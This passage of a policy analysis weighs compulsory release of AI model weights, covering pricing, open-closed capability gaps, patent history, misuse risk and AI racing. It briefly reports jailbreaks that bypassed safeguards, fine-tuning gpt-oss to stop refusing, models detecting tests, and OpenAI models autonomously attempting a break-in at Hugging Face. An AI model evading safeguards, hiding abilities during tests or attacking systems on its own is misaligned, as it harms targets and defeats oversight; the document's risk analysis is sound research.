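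Customers may also stay with the original developer because their chats, tools and settings are there, but they do leave if the saving is large enough. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Under a mandate, Lindy could have kept using Claude and changed only the company that ran it. It could then have kept benefiting from its experience with Claude, an advantage it would not get from another developer's equally capable model.

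### Prices after voluntary releases

When several companies can host the same model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. American firms such as Fireworks and Together already host models commercially. Epoch AI's records show Fireworks running DeepSeek and Kimi models, and Together running GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, a study that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) add that open models let firms build specialised services without training a model from scratch. But they warn that these firms may come to depend on the large developers whose models they use.

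The largest price difference came with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

However, open weights do not guarantee a low price. Kimi K3 launched at $3 and $15, and it uses about twice as many tokens as a typical model to do the same work. Taboga reports that one standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, but only $640 with Grok 4.5, a weaker closed model.

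*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that from 2020 to 2026 the price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. The flagship result is only weak evidence that open models put little pressure on the leading developers' best products, because Du sorted models into classes partly by price. A flagship that became cheap enough would drop out of its class, which makes flagship prices look more stable than they were.

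Du also finds that prices fell faster after May 2024, when DeepSeek released a very cheap open-weight model. OpenAI launched the much cheaper GPT-4o in the same month, and the analysis uses only 62 prices, so it cannot separate the effect of open weights from the effects of other competition and better technology.

Du's estimates of concentration have the same problem. The HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Anthropic's closed models also took many of OpenAI's customers in those years, so open weights explain only part of the fall.

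### More use, but not less use of closed models

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, show how use has changed. Taboga's estimates compare the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with all other models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
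| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the year after DeepSeek R1, the four developers lost almost no share. They then lost most of their share in six months, but customers used their closed models nearly 40 times as much as at the start. Other developers, many of them Chinese companies with open weights, gained mainly because the market grew quickly.

Tokens are a poor measure of revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that closed models tend to handle more valuable tasks, while open models handle large volumes of lower-value work. In 2025, closed models cost on average six times as much per token as open ones. If that ratio still held and all other models were priced like open ones, the four developers' 23% of tokens would account for about 64% of spending. OpenRouter also handles only a small share of the world's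 AI use, and its customers are unusually willing to switch models.

### The firms just behind the leaders

A strong free model can hurt the leaders' weaker competitors more than the leaders. Taboga compared share prices around the launches of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times. After R1's launch in January 2025, Nvidia had the biggest loss, 17%, because investors thought developers might need fewer chips. After K3's launch in July 2026, the biggest losses were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), which fell 35%, and MiniMax, which fell 17%. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%.

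Zhipu and MiniMax sold models of similar quality to Kimi K3 and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large cloud and consumer businesses, lost about 1% each. It is unclear from these figures how much of any fall the launches caused, because companies were also reporting earnings and the war between the United States and Iran escalated during the second period. The contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, so their prices may not be reliable.

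Still, the pattern suggests that a mandate could seriously hurt smaller developers. If OpenAI had to give away its best model, a smaller developer would struggle to charge for a slightly worse one. Some would build on OpenAI's weights, as DeepSeek built on Meta's and Alibaba's, but others might stop training large models. A mandate would therefore increase the number of firms running models but could reduce the number developing them.

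### How far behind are open-weight models?

A mandate matters less if open-weight models soon catch up anyway. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The gap was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

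The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and about as well on longer ones as a closed model from November 2025. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

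Estimates of how far behind open models are depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers of open models may be preparing more aggressively for the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists several more estimates.

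| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 |
| CAISI, 2026, according to ORF Middle East | DeepSeek V4 against the best US models | About 8 |
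| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures, because leading developers sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves and nobody outside can test them.

### How much sooner would a mandate make models available?

Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *L* months, and a law requires developers to publish their weights *d* months after launch. The law then makes that level of ability freely available earlier by

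max(0, *L* − *d*) months

If *L* is eight months and *d* is three, the public gets the ability five months sooner. If *d* is nine, the law makes no difference, because an equally capable open-weight model has already appeared.

| Gap without a mandate (*L*) | Release after 3 months | Release after 6 months | Release after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
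| 8 months | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 months | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A long delay before release gives a developer time to earn money and find dangerous flaws, but it removes most of the competitive benefit along with the risk. Release then mainly helps customers who want to keep using a particular model with a different host, or after its developer has retired it.

The gap also differs between abilities. On Epoch AI's figures, it is about four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking. A law requiring release after five months would therefore not make general ability available any sooner, but would make hacking ability available one to two months sooner, the opposite of what a policy meant to help ordinary businesses should do.

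The formula assumes that developers will keep releasing open-weight models voluntarily, but they may not. Meta has already moved to a closed flagship model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than OpenAI's closed models. If the main Chinese developers also stopped and the gap between open and closed models grew to 18 months, compulsory release after nine months would make new abilities openly available nine months sooner. But a mandate could also shorten the gap by giving open-weight developers better models to build on.

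A law would also have to define "launch". Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. If the deadline for releasing weights were counted from the date a model went on general sale, a developer could postpone it by selling only to chosen customers or using the model in its own products.

### Would developers still invest?

The same two numbers determine how long a developer can earn money from a model before an equally good one is free. In the earlier pricing example, a developer spent $300 million on training and earned $6 a month from each customer to cover it. Suppose those earnings stop once an equivalent open-weight model appears. With a gap of eight months, the developer needs 6.25 million customers to recover its training costs. If the law requires release after three months, the developer needs 16.7 million. If the law requires release after nine months,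 the developer still needs 6.25 million, because the equivalent model appears a month before the deadline.

In practice, earnings do not stop so suddenly. Use of the leaders' closed models kept growing after DeepSeek R1 was released. Demand for chips did not collapse as investors had feared, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. But OpenAI's own model, sold by another host, would be a much closer substitute than DeepSeek R1 was, and OpenAI would know about this competition before it started training. It might then spend less on the model, or more on products that need its servers.

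### When Bell had to share its patents

The best historical evidence on compulsory sharing and innovation concerns patents. In the 1950s the Bell System, owned by AT&T, ran most American telephone services. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and its laboratories had invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949 to split off Western Electric. The January 1956 settlement left Bell whole but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free to nearly any company that asked. Bell could charge reasonable royalties for later patents, but had to stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

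Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and field that had received the same number of earlier citations. Over the first five years, the settlement raised citations by 17%, or about 1,000. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies. Citation trends for the two groups of patents had been similar before the terms of the settlement became known, which supports attributing the increase to the settlement, although citations are an imperfect measure of innovation.

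Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in the published version that the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. The government had mainly wanted more competition in telephone equipment, but Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could use Bell's technology but had almost no one to sell to. In other industries, Bell did not control the customers and could not enter the market itself.

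Google and Meta are in a similar position to Bell. Publishing the weights of Gemini or Meta's assistant would not put a rival's assistant on Android phones or in WhatsApp. It might help a firm that makes software for factories or laboratories, where Google has less control over the customers. But AI developers, unlike Bell, are free to enter those markets, so they would be a greater threat to a start-up there than Bell was.

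Bell did less work building on its own patents, but the increase in other companies' work was larger than Bell's decline. This is only mildly reassuring about investment in AI, because Bell was a regulated monopoly whose allowed profits depended on how much it invested, and the free licences covered only inventions it had already made. Leading AI developers have no such protection, and a permanent mandate would cover all their future models. A single order to publish existing models would be closer to the Bell case, but those models would soon be out of date, and developers might expect another order.

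### Permission without skill, and the reverse

A more extreme case followed the First World War, when the US government confiscated German-owned patents and licensed them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 727 of these patents in chemistry. They compared 336 narrow fields where firms had taken out licences with thousands of similar fields where they had not. Licensing raised the number of patents by American inventors by about 20%. Patents by French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so a general boom in those fields is unlikely to explain the result.

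The full effect took eight or nine years to appear because the patents did not contain everything a chemist needed to know. In 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from one of the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had omitted vital details from its patent on making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. American firms gradually acquired the skill by trying to make the products themselves. German firms returned to the American market and resumed patenting there in the 1920s, but they could reasonably regard the confiscation as a wartime exception.

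Model weights provide a working product but little explanation of how its developer built it, whereas a patent describes an invention and leaves the licensee to learn how to make it. A company that received Claude's weights could be selling access to the model within days, but it would learn much less about training a successor than the American chemists learned about making dyes and drugs.

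## How much misuse would compulsory release of weights add?

Once a model's weights were published, people could start misusing it as quickly as competitors could start selling it. The best evidence on how much misuse this would add concerns hacking. A mandate in 2026 would have made advanced hacking skills freely available a few months before an open-weight model supplied similar ones. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, which could do far more damage.

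### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, as it could through an API. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces the benefits and risks of open models to the same properties. For example, an open model attracts hospitals because they can use it privately, but that privacy also protects criminals.

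The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have already adapted many open-weight models to do harmful tasks or ignore safeguards. A developer that finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Publishing the weights of last year's Claude could therefore make this year's easier to misuse, even if Anthropic kept the new weights private.

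Closed models are far from secure, though. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. A fair comparison is between published weights and an API whose safeguards users can bypass but its owner can repair.

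### How to measure the added risk

A model that can explain how a virus spreads may add little danger, because a library book can explain it too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a six-step method for measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to existing dangers. They tried it on two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
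|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attacker | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated search tools | Photo editing and face-swapping already existed; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
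| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way | Many documented victims; a non-expert can make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models can run on a phone |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to tools | Models already released will stay in use |

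They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right about the dangers, but they had not shown that open models increased those dangers.

Models that produce fake sexual images are already free, so a mandate to publish the weights of a leading chatbot would probably add less to that problem than its severity suggests. The reassuring conclusion about software flaws depended on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically. AI models have become far better at hacking since 2024, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

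### How small risks add up

The main objection to the method is that small increases in risk can add up. If each release raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous one, a regulator might approve every release, and after 12 of them the chance would have risen by six points.

To estimate how much misuse a mandate would add, a regulator would need to compare the world with the mandate to the world without it, instead of assessing one model at a time. Suppose a law made three developers publish equally capable models on the same day. Each model would add almost nothing given the other two, but together they would let anyone download a model with abilities that no downloadable model had before.

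Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. In practice, most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### OpenAI tries to misuse its own model

OpenAI made one of the most careful attempts at such a comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power but could not train such a model from scratch. As this attacker might, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut such refusals to almost zero without making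 the model less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

The study compared the results with those of three open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

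The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The other version improved little after training on 264 hacking challenges. On simulated attacks against a network, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

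Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, but would not significantly advance them. They gave gpt-oss extra training that they did not give the competing open models, so they may have underestimated what attackers could already do and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was small, and an attacker with better data might have got more out of gpt-oss.

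The study gives reasonable support for OpenAI's decision about gpt-oss, but much less for a mandate covering stronger models. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "High" level in biology, and a law covering the best models would have included it.

### How well can open-weight models hack?

A year later, open-weight models had improved a lot. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights.

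One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Each model received the flawed software and had to build an attack. The most capable closed models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did.

In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened if a model set off an alarm, so the result shows a threat to small, badly protected organisations more than to a bank.

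The open models also cost less to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt on this network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the much less capable DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude.

Safeguards did little to prevent misuse of the open models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. But when CAISI asked it to build attacks on ten software flaws without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

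In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the published model for Anthropic and found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could build complete attacks by itself, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

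When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. For Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to such fixes. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing power. A web page containing such an attack could have read files, without a click, on the computer of anyone who visited it with one of those versions.

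A Russian-language news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October after Epoch AI alerted it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on it.

### Have attacks become more common?

Breaking into a browser in a test does not mean that criminals are doing it, because an attacker still has to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and make money from what they steal. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects AI newsletter, argued in early October that little had changed in the more than a month since GLM-5.3 was released. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger.

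Then a wave of critical flaws, which some called "Black October", became public. By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) was less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his argument but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the number of security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

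If the figures are right, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled even though their share has held steady. A share of 1.4% means 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the fewer than 50,000 recorded in 2025. The number may rise further, since attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws. But a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used against thousands of companies, so the number is a poor measure of total damage.

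These figures also can't show how much open weights contributed. Closed models found many of the flaws, GLM-5.3 was available for only part of the year, and an attack usually doesn't reveal which model its author used.

### Do defenders gain as much?

The skill that helps an attacker break in also helps a company find its weaknesses first. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) cites Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off a break-in attempt in July 2026. The attempt came from OpenAI's own models, acting autonomously, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it.

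Defenders have the advantage of seeing all their own code and testing it before anyone else gets it. But they have to worry about every flaw, while an attacker needs only one, and finding flaws is often quicker than repairing them. The organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Publishing a repair can also show an attacker where to look, as in the Firefox experiment.

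Many defenders don't need the weights, because a company can check its code with a closed model through an API. A mandate would mainly help defenders that the developer turns away, that can't afford the API price, or that can't send their code to another company. These could include a small security firm in a country with no access to Mythos. Such defenders matter, but a mandate would help defenders less than AI itself does.

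The same is true of independent safety research. Researchers need weights to study a model's internal workings and to repeat experiments after the developer has retired the model from its API. AISI's transparency team uses open weights. But researchers already have many open-weight models, so a mandate would mainly help them study behaviour that appears only in the strongest models. It also wouldn't cover training data, which Kapoor and colleagues say researchers need to study questions such as where a model's biases come from.

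### Biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that several companies launched models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Some of the most useful safeguards, such as software that screens each conversation, work only while the developer controls access. A mandate to release these models' weights would give everyone access to the models that worried the developers, without much of the protection they had added.

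Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those models were much weaker than today's, but a lack of information may not be what stops most would-be attackers, who also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

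CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows weaker safeguards but does not establish that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

Filtering hazardous material out of training data can help, depending on how thoroughly a developer does it. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability. The stricter filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested worked much better. A developer that knew it would have to publish its weights could filter strictly from the start, though this might make the model less useful to medical researchers.

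Biological defences take longer to put in place than software defences. Mozilla can send a repair to Firefox users within days, but nobody can strengthen people's immune systems that quickly. Governments can require companies that make DNA to screen orders, and they can stockpile medicines, but these measures take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

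The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as yet to happen and makes nine predictions about how the first might occur. Without such an attack to study, estimates of the danger depend on laboratory tests and judgement.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a mandate makes a dangerous ability freely available five months early. Criminals make 20 serious attempts a month to use it, and having the weights raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 6%. The number of extra successful attacks is then

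5 months × 20 attempts × 0.01 = 1

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 |
| The ability arrives two months early instead of five | 0.4 |
| Criminals make 40 attempts a month with or without the mandate | 2 |
| The chance of success rises by 0.1 points | 0.1 |
| The chance of success rises by five points | 5 |
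| The mandate itself doubles attempts from 20 to 40 a month | 7 |
| Defenders use the weights too, and the chance falls to 4% | −1 |

Doubling the months, the attempts or the rise in success doubles the result, but the three are not known equally well. Researchers can estimate the months from the gap between open and closed models and the delay that the law allows. Security firms see at least some of the attempts. But nobody has measured how much having the weights raises an attacker's chance of success against a real target, and plausible guesses could differ by a factor of 50 or more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

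Safety tests provide almost no evidence about the row where attempts double. Without the mandate, criminals make 100 attempts and succeed in five; with it, they make 200 and succeed in 12. Most of the increase comes from people who would not otherwise have tried, perhaps because they expected a developer to notice them.

The calculation also leaves out the damage from each success, which matters more than anything in the table when comparing different kinds of misuse. An extra break-in at a small company might cost a few thousand dollars, while an extra biological attack could kill many people. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a mandate that adds several successful hacks a year and reject one that adds a 1% chance of a deadly epidemic.

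### What governments could do with the weights

Even with a mandate, someone working alone is unlikely to own the 14 or more powerful chips needed to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so they would probably have to rent access from a hosting company. The host could watch for misuse if the law or its own policy required it. A government could run the model on its own machines, pay for the kind of extra training that Wallace and colleagues tested, and have skilled hackers direct it.

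The most powerful states would gain less than this suggests. They can train their own strong models, and the state-sponsored Chinese group that automated its attacks in 2025 used a commercial one. The largest gains would probably go to governments that have money, chips and hackers but no leading AI developer. These governments would also get a model that nobody could switch off in a crisis.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have done the opposite of a mandate, placing export controls on the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials would normally have refused a licence to send such weights outside a group of allied countries. The department estimated that fewer than five models exceeded the threshold. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, explains that the Trump administration withdrew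 the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

That rule did not cover published weights, and it could not have stopped a Chinese developer from releasing its own model. But it shows how sharply a mandate could conflict with security policy. If an American law made developers publish their weights to help domestic start-ups, the Russian and North Korean governments could download them the same day. A law that gave the weights only to domestic firms would reduce this problem, as long as none of those firms leaked the weights.

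### Why past releases may understate the risk

Most of this evidence comes from voluntary releases. A mandate would also cover models that companies keep closed because they consider them dangerous, and it could give defenders less time to prepare. Defenders now have time to prepare for a typical open-weight model's abilities because somewhat better closed models are already on sale when it is released. If a law required release at launch, defenders and attackers would get the newest abilities at the same time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends its most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. A mandate with little or no delay would repeatedly lead to releases near the riskier end of that scale.

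Mythos gives a rough idea of how much sooner compulsory release would spread hacking skills. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out in late August. If the two are about equally good at hacking, as Anthropic's tests suggest, compulsory release of Mythos's weights at launch would have made such skills freely available nearly five months earlier. Release three months after launch would have done so about seven weeks earlier. The difference could be larger, because Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models on a broader set of tests.

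This timing weakens Lambert's original argument that the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release show an open Mythos in April would have done little harm. By late August, selected defenders had been using Mythos for months, although it is uncertain how much this helped, since VulnCheck found so few flaws marked as fixed. An open release in April would have let anyone use the same skills on software that nobody had checked with such a model.

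Tests before release may miss dangers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly detect tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release, when the weights could not be withdrawn.

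## Is AI safer with many developers or few?

Mandated access could make AI safer or more dangerous even if nobody misused the data or models, because it could change how many companies develop the most capable models and how close those companies are in capability. A small group of leading developers is easier to supervise and can more easily agree to slow down. But it also holds more power, and a fault in one of its models can affect thousands of products. Most mandates would mainly add firms that build on existing models, so the dangers of more companies competing to develop the most capable ones apply only partly to these mandates.

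### Two ways to add companies

A company that builds a coding tool on Claude has no say in how carefully Anthropic tests the next Claude. A new leading developer decides for itself how much to test its models, when to launch them and whether to join an agreement to slow down. The earlier evidence suggests the four kinds of access would affect these two kinds of company very differently.

| What the law opens | Leading developers | Firms building on existing models |
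|---|---|---|
| A user's own data | Little change | Somewhat more |
| Bulk datasets | Perhaps one or two more, if they also have money and chips | Little change |
| Paid API access | Little change | Many more |
| Weights | Possibly fewer, if smaller developers give up training | Many more |

Arguments about racing therefore apply mostly to bulk data. They also apply to weights, but there the reason is that publishing them shrinks the leader's advantage.

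### How a race can make developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

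In a safe success, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how able any team is, including itself. All *n* teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. Its carelessness does harm only if it wins, so the cost is ε multiplied by 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

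*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, so its missing precautions are less likely to matter, while the benefit of skipping them stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own ability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

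| What each team knows | Enmity (*e*) | Range of ability (*µ*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Its own ability | 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |

Nobody knows the real values of *e* and *µ*, so these percentages are not forecasts. They show how much the risk depends on things other than the number of teams. In the second row, halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. In the last row, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

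Adding a team also changes the risk less when there are already many. With the values in the first row, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, while a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. AI already has several leading developers, so in this model one more would change the risk only slightly.

A narrower lead could matter more than a larger number of teams. When everyone's ability is known, the best team always wins, and it chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk. This version of the model is probably the closest to today's AI industry, where developers can test each other's products. An access mandate is meant to help competitors catch up, so in this model it could raise the risk even if the number of teams stayed the same.

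The result relies on strong assumptions. The race ends when one team wins, whereas a real developer that launches two months late can still sell its model. The teams also face no regulator or lawsuits. The most important assumption is that safety only slows a team down. If customers and staff prefer careful companies, competition could improve safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him explaining that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which makes others race too, and that a company could set the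 same example from second place. Amodei is also describing his own company's good influence, and his account does not measure how much safety work resulted.

### Can a few companies agree to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

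On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

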